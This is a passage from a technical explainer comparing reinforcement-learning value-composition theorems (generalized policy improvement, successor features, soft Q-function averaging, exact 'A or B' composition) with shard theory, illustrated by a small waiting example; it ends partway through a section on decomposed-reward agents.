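# Do theorems about composing value functions apply to decision influences trained jointly on one reward?

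## What are value composition and shard theory, and where do their assumptions differ?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called reward. Value composition is a group of reinforcement learning techniques that let an agent combine what it learned from several rewards into behaviour for a new reward, without further training. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a hypothesis about what reinforcement produces in a learner, whether a person or a neural network. They describe an agent's values as a collection of influences on its decisions that were all produced by past reward and are each active only in some contexts.

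Value composition and shard theory both describe an agent that chooses actions by combining several parts, each of which is a function of state and action. Value composition has theorems about such agents, and shard theory has none. Whether those theorems apply to shard theory's agents depends on how the parts were formed, and the two literatures make different assumptions about that.

### States, values and logits

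At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which contains all the information relevant to the decision, and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is a single number, and moves to the next state $s'$. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. A good agent makes the discounted sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$ large. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

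A small problem, the waiting example, illustrates these definitions. It has one state and three actions. Left gives 1 unit of reward A, Right gives 1 unit of reward B, and either action ends the episode. Wait gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's total reward is A plus B.

The action value, or Q-function, of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

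$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\right]$$

The words "then follow $\pi$" do a lot of work. In the waiting example Left and Right are worth 1 under every policy, because nothing comes after them. Wait is worth 0.9 times whatever the agent goes on to collect. For an agent that would keep waiting forever, that is 0. For an agent that acts optimally from the next step on, the values obey

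$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

and since the best action next time is worth 1, Wait is worth $0+0.9\times 1=0.9$. The correct answer is therefore to take Left or Right at once, and never to wait.

Many agents choose at random, with better odds for better actions. A neural network that serves as a policy typically produces one unnormalized score for each action, the logit $z(s,a)$, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

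$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp z(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\exp z(s,b)}$$

Action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, while raising one logit by 1 multiplies that action's odds relative to each other action by $e$, about 2.7.

The soft Q-function belongs to an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. With a temperature $\alpha$ that sets the size of the bonus, the optimal one satisfies

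$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')}{\alpha}\right]$$

and the optimal policy is the softmax of $Q_{\text{soft}}/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the logarithm of the sum turns into the plain maximum of the earlier equation.

A soft Q-function divided by $\alpha$ can serve as the logits of a softmax policy, but it also predicts reward, and the equation above relates its values in one state to its values in the next. The logits of an ordinary policy network don't have to satisfy such an equation, so they can be any scores that produce good enough behaviour.

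### Reusing learned skills on a new reward

Training an agent from scratch for every new reward is expensive, and often wasteful, since the new reward may be a mixture of things that the agent can already get. Barreto and colleagues made this reuse, or transfer, the purpose of *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their method starts by writing each reward as a weighted sum of features. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) gives the form as

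$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')^{\top}w$$

where $\phi$ is a list of measurable features of what just happened and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. In the waiting example two features suffice, the amount of A and the amount of B that the agent has just received. The weights (1, 0) describe a task that pays only for A, the weights (0, 1) a task that pays only for B, and the weights (1, 1) the full problem. An agent that has learned a policy for each of the first two tasks can treat the third as nothing more than a new pair of weights. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) reads the weights as preferences among the features, which is a natural reading, as long as one remembers that they come with the task and that somebody other than the agent supplies them.

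The successor features of a policy, written $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$, are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent follows that policy. Because the reward is linear in the features, the product $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w$ is the action value of the old policy on the new reward, and computing it takes one multiplication per feature. The agent then takes the action that has the highest value under any of its old policies. This step is called generalized policy improvement (GPI), and there is a theorem about how well the resulting agent performs. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports good policies on unseen tasks "almost instantaneously". Other work, including *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), combines the softmax policies that agents learn when they receive a bonus for randomness.

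Two conditions in this set-up matter for the comparison with shard theory. First, in the standard description, the agent learned each old policy $\pi_i$ as the solution to a separate task with its own weights $w_i$. Second, all the tasks share the same features, so one list of measurements can express all their rewards. The second condition is less strict, since the 2018 transfer paper proves guarantees even for some rewards that no weighting of the features reproduces.

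### What shard theory holds

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes Pope and Turner's original proposal. They describe human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events, and call each such influence a shard. In their example of a friendship-shard, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment, the process that selects which mental events to strengthen, then gives more weight to the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The next time the friend is nearby, those thoughts come more readily and push the person towards the friend's company.

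David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, traces the mechanism from birth. A newborn's cortex starts out with random connections and produces random behaviour, until by luck a lollipop lands on the baby's tongue. The sugar activates a reward circuit wired in by the genome. That circuit has no way to identify which thoughts were responsible, so it follows a crude rule. Udell guesses that it does something like strengthen every computation of the last 30 seconds that was not already running just before. If one of those computations responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field by moving the hand towards it, it becomes more likely to fire when a red disk next appears, and it is strengthened further if it leads to more sugar. When crying brings the lollipop within reach, the reward that follows strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and they grow into one larger shard.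 A wiki entry by Udell and Noosphere89 extends the same principle to artificial networks, where a reinforced circuit will trigger more easily on similar inputs later.

The rule also strengthens behavior that didn't help produce the reward. Udell notes that random twitches in the half-minute before a reward get some of the credit. Most of these twitches fade because they don't reliably precede reward, but he expects some to survive as tics.

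Nothing in this story gives the agent the aim of obtaining reward, a point Turner develops in a separate essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for putting trash away. Turner argues that the reward mechanically strengthens whatever subroutines were running, here the ones that recognize trash, look for it and put it away, and that what the robot ends up pursuing depends on those subroutines. He thinks it is usually a mistake to read the reward as a signal to the robot of how good it is to have the trash gone. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. Udell uses heroin as a human example. People know it would massively activate their reward circuitry, and most avoid it because they can foresee what a strengthened drug habit would do to everything else they care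 about.

Pope and Turner describe bidding rather than maximization. An agent with a model of the world considers plans, and each active shard pushes for some of them. A baby's juice-shard fires in ways that made plans ending in juice more likely to go ahead in the past. The shard needs no foresight to do this; it can be a habit of bringing juice to mind at the right moment. Lawrence Chan distilled the theory into nine theses in December 2022, including one about bidding. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a 2026 forum discussion, reproduces the list. Three other theses bear on composition: that agents are well modelled as made of shards, that shards mostly concern things in the agent's model of the world (such as juice rather than the sensation of reward), and that the reward function is a poor description of what the agent optimizes. The rest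 cover matters such as which shards gain power over time and how far a designer can steer the outcome. One commenter in that discussion thinks the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but doubts that the description will hold for more capable and reflective ones.

### Ways of putting numbers on a shard

Theorems are hard to apply to shards because shard theory has no agreed mathematical definition of one. Both supporters and critics make this complaint. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, which calls the agenda promising, describes a "dreadful problem": there is no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts, and so no easy way to prove a given explanation wrong. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* agrees with many of the individual claims but judges that, for artificial agents, they do not yet add up to a theory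 with enough formal predictions. It also objects that the usual definition of a shard, a set of computations that proved useful for reaching reward, excludes a twitch that was strengthened by accident, even though the twitch affects behaviour. Chan's earlier assessment is repeated in the comments on that post: as far as he could tell, the theory makes no specific claims about the form of the bids, the weight of each shard or how the bids combine into an action.

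Several people have filled the gap, each differently. The proposal closest to value composition appears in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Each shard that the context activates computes log probabilities for the actions, high for those it favours; the last layer of the network adds these up, and a softmax converts the total into a choice. Adding a gate $g_i(s)$, a number set by the context that scales how strongly part $i$ counts, gives

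$$\pi(a\mid s)=\operatorname{softmax}_a\left(\sum_i g_i(s)\,z_i(s,a)\right)$$

A shard is dormant when its gate is near zero. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) similarly describes loosely coupled subnetworks, each implementing some behaviour that earned reward, which compete through a softmax or a comparable function. It presents this as an empirical guess. A network might instead split up its interpretations of the situation and then compute a single action, or it might be one tangled circuit with no separable parts.

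The game-theoretic framework assigns numbers to shards rather than actions. Its example has two shards, Fatman, which likes doughnuts, and Littleboy, which likes being thin. Each gets bids according to what the agent believes about its surroundings. A doughnut in the room gives Fatman 10 bids and Littleboy 1, a doughnut next door gives them 5 and 1, and a mirror gives them 1 and 10. The framework doesn't specify how to combine bids when two of these contexts occur together. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, adding the bids gives Fatman 15 against 2, or 88% of the total, while multiplying them gives 50 against 1, or 98%. Multiplying bids amounts to adding their logarithms, so the multiplying rule is a softmax over shards, whereas the gated sum has a softmax over actions. If the agent draws one shard at random according to its share and does what that shard favours, no other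 shard can stop it. In a sum of logits, one strongly negative score can outweigh mild support for an action from every other part.

Udell offers a third version, in which shards approximate a utility function. A utility function ranks all possible worlds, and no brain could store that ranking, so the agent carries a rough factorization of it into a few shards, each standing for one term. If the shards bargained perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it maximized the blended function. Shards in this version are much like the parts in value composition, but this version fits poorly with the habit-like juice-shard.

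So the gated sum is one of several formalizations, and a result about it does not automatically apply to shard theory, but it does allow a direct comparison. The formula describes a composed agent if the gates are fixed and $z_i=Q_i/\alpha$, where each $Q_i$ is a soft Q-function for some reward. It describes a sharded agent if the $z_i$ are whatever training produced. The two agents can have the same architecture, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart even by their gates, although the composed agent's gates are weights that came with a new task and the sharded agent's are learned along with everything else.

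### Two questions about any part

What separates the two cases is the history of the parts, and two questions about that history have independent answers.

Value composition and shard theory differ in whether each part has its own reward. In value composition, the policy for a task that rewards only A is learned from A alone, and experience with B never changes it. The friendship-shard has no separate reward. One reward system responds to smiles, sugar and much else, and the learning process receives a single quantity that doesn't indicate which shard it was for. Under Udell's 30-second rule, a shard even gets credit for reward that another shard brought about, as long as the first shard was active at the time.

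One difference is whether a part learned alone or while the whole agent was acting under its joint policy, the policy that the combined agent follows, as opposed to the one the part would follow by itself. The values a part learns alone depend on the choices it would make later, and the combined agent may never make those choices. For example, Wait is worth 0.9 only to an agent that then takes Left or Right. A shard, by contrast, is shaped only by rewards that follow actions the other active shards also helped choose.

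Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Each part learned alone | Parts learned while the joint policy acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Each part had its own reward** | Value composition: successor features with GPI, and sums of separately learned soft Q-functions | Decomposed-reward agents: one value estimate for each kind of reward, all learned from the combined agent's behaviour |
| **All parts had one common reward** | Ensembles: several agents trained separately on the same task, with their outputs averaged | Shard theory, and any policy network trained as a whole on a single reward |

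A part in the top left cell is a separately optimized part, meaning it is the optimal action-value function for its own reward or comes from the optimal policy for that reward. A part in the bottom right cell is a jointly trained influence, meaning its effect on the choice of action developed alongside the others under one shared reward. The second term is deliberately broader than "shard", since it includes the useless twitch and doesn't assume that Pope and Turner are right about how such influences behave.

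Each of the other two cells changes only one thing. In the waiting example, an agent could keep separate estimates of future A and future B and train both on whatever the combined agent does, which changes only the training conditions. Training five networks separately on A plus B and averaging their outputs changes only the reward. If a theorem holds in one of these cells and fails in the other, we can tell which change made it fail.

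Shard theory's place in the table is less certain than it looks, and the uncertainty is all about the first question. To explain how different values could arise inside one model, Pope has described a network in which each layer handles exactly one kind of task and the reward for a task changes only the layer responsible. Those layers would nominally share one reward signal, but each would in effect have its own, which would move them up a row. Pope grants that real specialization is nowhere near that strict and that real credit assignment is noisy. Udell's factored utility function also suggests separate rewards, since a shard that stands for one term of a utility function seems to have something very like its own reward. But that term describes what the shard pursues after training, whereas the table sorts parts by the signal that trained them. A baby whose juice-shard reliably seeks juice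 may never have been rewarded for juice as such, only for sugar, and that reward also strengthened whatever else was active when the sugar arrived.

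## Which composition theorems need parts that are optimal for their own rewards?

In value composition, each part usually comes from solving one task. Some of the theorems need parts that are optimal for their own rewards, but the basic theorem about generalized policy improvement (GPI) holds for any collection of policies, however bad. The proofs show this difference more clearly than the statements do, because they contain the step that uses optimality and fails without it.

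### Adding up optimal values

The most obvious way to combine two value functions is to add them. In the waiting example, an agent that is optimal for reward A alone values Left at 1, Right at 0 and Wait at 0.9, since it can wait once and then take Left. For reward B, the values of Left and Right are swapped.

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values for A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Optimal values for B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
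| Their sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Correct values for A plus B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest sum will wait forever and earn nothing, because waiting brings it back to the same state with the same sums. The first part's 0.9 is correct if the agent goes on to take Left, and the second part's is correct if it goes on to take Right. The sum counts both, but the agent can take only one of these actions because either one ends the episode.

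Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, prove that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, with no negative weights, then the same weighted sum of the old optimal values is never less than the optimal value for the new reward. Suppose the old rewards are A and B. The best policy for the new reward can't beat the optimal policy for A on reward A, or the optimal policy for B on reward B. Adding these two inequalities, with their weights, gives the result. In the waiting example, the state is worth 1 to each separate agent, so the upper bound is 2, while the true optimum is 1. The proof requires each part to be optimal for its own reward. If both agents always wait, each has a value of 0, and their sum is below the true optimum of 1.

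Nemecek and Parr use this bound to decide whether to train a new policy for a new task. Their agent compares the upper bound with what its best stored policy would earn, and trains only if the relative gap exceeds a threshold. In one grid world, with a threshold of 10%, the agent could skip training about two-thirds of the time. On the waiting example the gap is 100%, so the agent would train a new policy even though both stored policies already earn the maximum. Kim, Park and Kim, in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the bound to negative weights. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative weight gives a lower bound, so for rewards with negative weights they replace the optimal value with a lower limit on what any policy could get.

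The problem comes from adding values that assume different future behaviour. Russell and Zimdars report in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such sums lead to suboptimal behaviour overall, and that the problem disappears if every part learns the values of the one policy the whole agent follows. GPI avoids the problem by never adding values from different policies.

### GPI works with any policies

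Suppose an agent has $n$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and, for each one, an estimate $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ of its action values for the current reward. Suppose also that no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$. The GPI agent acts according to

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Theorem 1 of *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* is the guarantee

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

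When the values are exact, the last term is zero, and the GPI agent does at least as well as the best of the old policies from every state and after every action. When there is only one old policy, this is Bellman's policy improvement theorem.

The proof for exact values is short. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the largest of the $n$ values. Imagine that the agent takes action $a$, follows $\pi$ for one more step, and is then credited with $Q_{\max}$. In the next state $\pi$ picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, which is at least as good as whatever $\pi_i$ would have picked there. So for every $i$

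$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\right]\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right]=Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

One step of lookahead therefore gives at least $Q_{\max}$. Further steps can't lower the result, and in the limit they give $Q^{\pi}$. The proof uses only one fact about the parts, the final equality, which holds for the action values of any policy. The proof therefore works regardless of how the agent obtained the policies or whether they perform well on any task.

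In the waiting example, the policy for A takes Left at once. On the reward A plus B, its values are 1 for Left, 1 for Right and 0.9 for Wait. The value of Right was 0 on A alone, but Right now earns a reward of 1 immediately, whatever the policy would do afterwards. The policy for B has the same three values on the new reward, so the maximum is also (1, 1, 0.9), and the agent correctly takes Left or Right. It would do so even if its only stored policy were one that always waits. That policy never earns a reward, but its values of (1, 1, 0) are correct, and acting greedily on them solves the problem.

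The maximum of several policies' value functions is usually not the value function of any one of them. GPI beats every old policy when different policies are best in different states, since the agent can then switch between them. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* proves a similar result for agents with a bonus for randomness. The result holds for any $n$ policies and their soft action values, and like GPI, it doesn't require the policies to be optimal for their own rewards.

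### Successor features make re-evaluation cheap

Theorem 1 does require a set of values for the current reward. The values that an agent stored while learning an old task are for the old reward, so the theorem does not justify using them. Barreto and colleagues themselves ask why an agent should evaluate $n$ old policies on the new task, where they may be mediocre, when the same effort could produce $n$ successively better policies for it.

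Successor features are their answer. The successor features $\psi^{\pi}$ satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

So any method that learns action values can learn successor features too. The agent does this once for each policy, and a new reward then needs only new weights. In the waiting example, the policy for A has these successor features:

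| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0 |

The weights (1, 0) give back the old values (1, 0, 0.9), and the weights (1, 1) give (1, 1, 0.9). The last row shows that after waiting, this policy will collect A and no B, information that was lost in the plain sum.

Shared features make it easier to evaluate old policies on a new task, but Theorem 1 doesn't require them. An agent could instead run its old policies on the new task and record the rewards, and the guarantee would be the same.

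The experiments didn't require optimal policies either. In one, an agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. At each change, the agent stored what it had learned, whether or not it had finished learning the task. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, the stored policies were themselves GPI policies. The arm trained on 4 of 12 targets, and training on any one of those 4 also improved its performance on the other targets, including the 8 it had never trained on.

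### A guarantee against the best possible policy

Theorem 1 compares the agent with its own old policies, which is little comfort if they are all bad. Barreto and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares it with the optimum. Let the new task have weights $w$, let the old tasks have weights $w_j$, and let each $\pi_j$ be optimal for its own $w_j$. Let $\phi_{\max}$ be the largest length that the feature vector can have. If the agent knows the values of the old policies on the new task to within $\epsilon$, then

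$$Q^{*}_{w}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

where $Q^{*}_{w}$ is the optimal action value for the new task. An agent that has solved a similar task before will do nearly as well as possible on this one.

By Theorem 1, the GPI agent is at least nearly as good as any $\pi_j$, so the proof only has to bound how far $\pi_j$ falls short of the optimum on the new reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the old and new reward for any action in any state. The proof first shows that the best achievable values on the old and new rewards differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. It then shows that the value of $\pi_j$ itself also changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ between the two rewards. The second step holds for any policy, but the first applies to $\pi_j$ only if $\pi_j$ is optimal for the old reward, since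 otherwise its value on that reward isn't the best achievable one.

The proof uses the shared features only in its last step, to bound $\delta$. If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\delta \le \phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_j\rVert$. Without shared features, the bound still holds in terms of $\delta$, but it no longer relates performance to a distance between weights. When Kim and colleagues restate the two theorems, only the second includes the condition that each policy is optimal for its own weights.

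A small extension of the waiting example shows that Theorem 2's guarantee can fail when a stored policy isn't optimal for its own reward. Put the original state behind a door, and start the agent outside, where it can Enter or Stay and both actions give zero reward. Its only stored policy always stays outside, and would always wait if it got in. Suppose this policy is labelled as the solution for weights (1, 1), and the new task has the same weights. The distance is then zero, so with exact values Theorem 2 would bound the loss at zero. But Enter and Stay are both worth 0 under the stored policy, so the GPI agent may stay outside forever, while an optimal agent enters, takes Left and earns 0.9. Theorem 1 still holds, but it only guarantees that the agent does no worse than the stored policy, which earns nothing.

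When the parts are optimal, Theorem 2 is true, but its bound can be very loose. In the original waiting example, the nearest old weights, (1, 0), are at distance 1 from (1, 1), and $\phi_{\max}$ is 1. The bound on the loss is therefore $2\times 1/0.1=20$, although no agent can lose more than 1 and the GPI agent loses nothing. Nemecek and Parr think the bound is close to the best possible using only the rewards. Their own bound is much tighter in their grid world because it also uses the values that the old policies achieved.

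### Averaging soft Q-functions

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) also adds value functions, but includes a bonus for randomness. Its agent is the composed version of the gated sum from the previous section, with equal gates.

Let $Q_1^*$ and $Q_2^*$ be the optimal soft Q-functions for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, with optimal policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$. The temperature is 1. The new reward is the average $r_C=\tfrac12(r_1+r_2)$, and the agent uses $Q_\Sigma=\tfrac12(Q_1^*+Q_2^*)$ as an approximation to the optimal soft Q-function $Q_C^*$ for that reward. Lemma 1 bounds the error of this approximation:

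$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_C^*(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_\Sigma(s,a)-C^*(s,a)$$

$$C^*(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1^*(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2^*(\cdot\mid s')\big)+\max_{a'}C^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $D_{1/2}$ is the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, which for a finite set of actions equals $-2\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1^*(a)\,\pi_2^*(a)}$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. $C^*$ has the form of a value function with this divergence as its reward. It is the total discounted divergence that an adversary could accumulate by steering the agent to the states where the two policies differ most.

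Lemma 1 is about the approximation. Theorem 1 of the same paper is about the agent that acts on it. If $\pi_\Sigma$ is the softmax policy for $Q_\Sigma$, its soft value on the averaged reward satisfies

$$Q_C^{\pi_\Sigma}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_C^*(s,a)-D^*(s,a)$$

$$D^*(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\Sigma}\left[C^*(s',a')+D^*(s',a')\right]$$

So the guaranteed performance gets worse as the two policies diverge in the states that the combined agent might reach. (The proof in the appendix has a factor of 1/2 in front of the divergence, which the main statement leaves out. Both versions are correct, and the one with the factor is tighter.)

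The proof uses one step of lookahead from $Q_\Sigma$, which requires the logarithm of $\sum_a\exp\tfrac12(Q_1^*+Q_2^*)$ in the next state. Writing $V_i^*$ for the logarithm of $\sum_a\exp Q_i^*$, this equals $\tfrac12(V_1^*+V_2^*)-\tfrac12D_{1/2}$. This identity is algebra about softmax policies and holds for any two functions. The next step requires optimality because it replaces $r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i^*]$ with $Q_i^*$. That replacement is the soft Bellman equation for reward $i$, which ordinary logits need not satisfy. The two rewards don't have to share any features and only have to belong to the same environment with the same discount.

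The sum still performs poorly in the waiting example when the policies include randomness. At a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the divergence by 0.1, the part for A assigns Wait a value of 0.94. It takes Left 65% of the time, waits 35% of the time and almost never takes Right. The part for B does the same with Left and Right swapped. The averaged scores are 0.5 for Left, 0.5 for Right and 0.94 for Wait, so the combined agent waits with probability 0.976 at every step. It collects about 0.10 of discounted averaged reward, while the optimal soft agent collects 0.45. For Wait, $C^*$ is about 1.8, $D^*$ is about 13 and the optimal soft value is only 0.58, so the theorem's guarantee permits any loss and isn't violated.

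Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that random policies compose better than deterministic ones, since the divergence between two different deterministic policies is infinite. They also say that without the bonus, $Q_\Sigma$ is not guaranteed to be close to the optimum. The infinite divergence is a little misleading, because the penalty is the divergence multiplied by the temperature. In the waiting example, the divergence grows without limit as the temperature falls, but the penalty approaches 0.2, which is finite but still too large to be useful.

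Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments went much better than the waiting example would suggest. In simulation, they trained one policy to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position. Averaging the two Q-functions brought the cylinder within 0.11 of the bottom-left target, as close as a policy trained directly for that target. They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the combined policy avoided it and succeeded in all 10. Unlike in the waiting example, one course of action can satisfy both rewards in these tasks. The results aren't strong evidence for the theorem, however, because averaging also worked with DDPG, a method with no randomness bonus, to which their analysis doesn't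 directly apply. For all three combined targets, averaging DDPG Q-functions brought the cylinder closer than training DDPG directly.

### Exact solutions for "A or B"

The average is meant for tasks that require both A and B. For tasks that require A or B, two results give the exact optimum, but only under strict limits on the rewards.

The first is from 2009. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, studies an agent that chooses the probabilities of its next state directly, and pays a cost for departing from how the system would move by itself. Each state $x$ has a running cost $q(x)$, and the task ends with a final cost $f(x)$ when the agent reaches a boundary state. If $v(x)$ is the lowest expected total cost from $x$, the quantity $z(x)=\exp(-v(x))$ obeys

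$$\exp(q(x))\,z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[z(x')\right]$$

where the expectation is over the system's own movement. The equation is linear in $z$, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Take several tasks with the same dynamics, running cost and boundary, and different final costs $f_k$. If the new task's final cost satisfies $\exp(-f)=\sum_k w_k\exp(-f_k)$ on the boundary, then $z=\sum_k w_k z_k$ everywhere, and the agent that follows from it is optimal.

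That agent's policy is a mixture of the old policies, with weights proportional to $w_k z_k(x)$. Like gates in shard theory, the weights depend on the state, and a part gets more weight when the agent is well placed to reach that part's goal. But these weights follow from the value functions, so they don't have to be learned separately. They also mix probabilities, whereas the gated sum adds logits.

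The parts in this theorem are normally optimal for their own final costs, but they only have to solve the linear equation. Todorov points out that a solution may be zero or negative in places, where it can't be $\exp(-v)$ for any cost, and that the composition stays exact as long as the total is positive. For a problem with 24,520 interior states, he built such parts by factorizing a matrix, so none of them had a task of its own. Sums of 40 or 70 of them approximated the solution well, except in some regions near the boundary where the total wasn't positive.

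van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carry the idea over to agents that choose among ordinary actions. They assume that each action always leads to the same next state, that there is no discount, and that the tasks' rewards differ only in the states where an episode ends. With temperature $\tau$ and non-negative weights that add up to 1, if the new reward in the end states is $\tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp(r_k/\tau)$, the optimal soft Q-function is

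$$Q^*=\tau\log\sum_k w_k\exp\frac{Q_k^*}{\tau}$$

The proof again uses a linear equation, this time for $\exp(Q/\tau)$. Each part's Q-function satisfies the equation because the part is optimal for its own reward. The equation is linear because each action has a fixed outcome. If outcomes were random, the proof would have to replace the exponential of an average with the average of the exponentials, and the two aren't generally equal. As the temperature goes to zero, the weights drop out and the optimal Q-function becomes the largest of the $Q_k^*$.

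The waiting example fits these conditions after two changes. Left and Right now lead to end states that give the reward, and a penalty of 0.1 per action replaces the discount. The optimal values for Left, Right and Wait are then (0.9, −0.1, 0.8) for A and (−0.1, 0.9, 0.8) for B. Their elementwise maximum, (0.9, 0.9, 0.8), is correct for a task that gives a reward of 1 in either end state. Their sum is (0.8, 0.8, 1.6), so an agent acting on it would wait.

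Van Niekerk and colleagues compare this maximum with GPI and note that theirs is optimal, while GPI guarantees only an improvement. GPI compares what the old policies would earn on the new reward, whereas this theorem compares what each old policy earned on its own reward, without re-evaluating it on the new one. This works only because the old tasks are identical until the episode ends. If the task for B also penalized the agent for crossing a puddle on the way, and the task for A didn't, the theorem would no longer apply, however well the agent had learned both.

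### The premises side by side

Only some composition theorems, then, require parts that are optimal for their own rewards. The requirement applies to Theorem 2, the upper bound on sums, averaged soft Q-functions and, with Todorov's small exception, exact composition. Theorem 1 instead requires the values of some policy on the current reward, and the logits of a jointly trained influence don't automatically provide those. Every result in the table also assumes that all the tasks take place in the same environment.

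| Result | What each part must be | What the rewards must share | Where the proof uses optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI, Theorem 1, and its soft version | The values of any policy on the current reward | Nothing, since the agent re-evaluates each policy | Nowhere |
| GPI, Theorem 2 | The values, on the current reward, of a policy that is optimal for its own reward | One feature basis | In comparing the best achievable values on two rewards |
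| Upper bound from a weighted sum | The optimal values for its own reward | The new reward is a non-negative weighted sum of the old ones | No policy can beat the part's own policy on the part's own reward |
| Averaged soft Q-functions | The optimal soft Q-function for its own reward | The new reward is the average of the old ones | In replacing reward plus discounted next value with the part's Q-function |
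| Exact "A or B", agent chooses next-state probabilities | A solution of the linear equation, normally the optimal one for its own final cost | Everything except final costs | Only in that an optimal part solves the linear equation |
| Exact "A or B", actions with fixed outcomes | The optimal soft Q-function for its own reward | Everything except rewards in end states | In putting each part into the linear equation |

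## What happens when parts learn together but each keeps its own reward?

Shards share a policy and have no rewards of their own. The parts of a decomposed-reward agent also share a policy, but each part estimates the value of its own kind of reward. These agents therefore show whether sharing a policy is enough to break composition. Their estimates add up correctly, provided that each one is based on what the combined agent will go on to do.

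### Values under one policy add up exactly

Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of component rewards, $r=\sum_i w_i r_i$, with constant weights. Let $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted sum of reward $i$ alone that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows the joint policy $\pi$. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\right]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]=\sum_i w_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

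The middle step only changes the order of the sums and the expectation, which is valid because every term is an average over the same possible futures. It doesn't require $\pi$ to be a good policy for any of the rewards.

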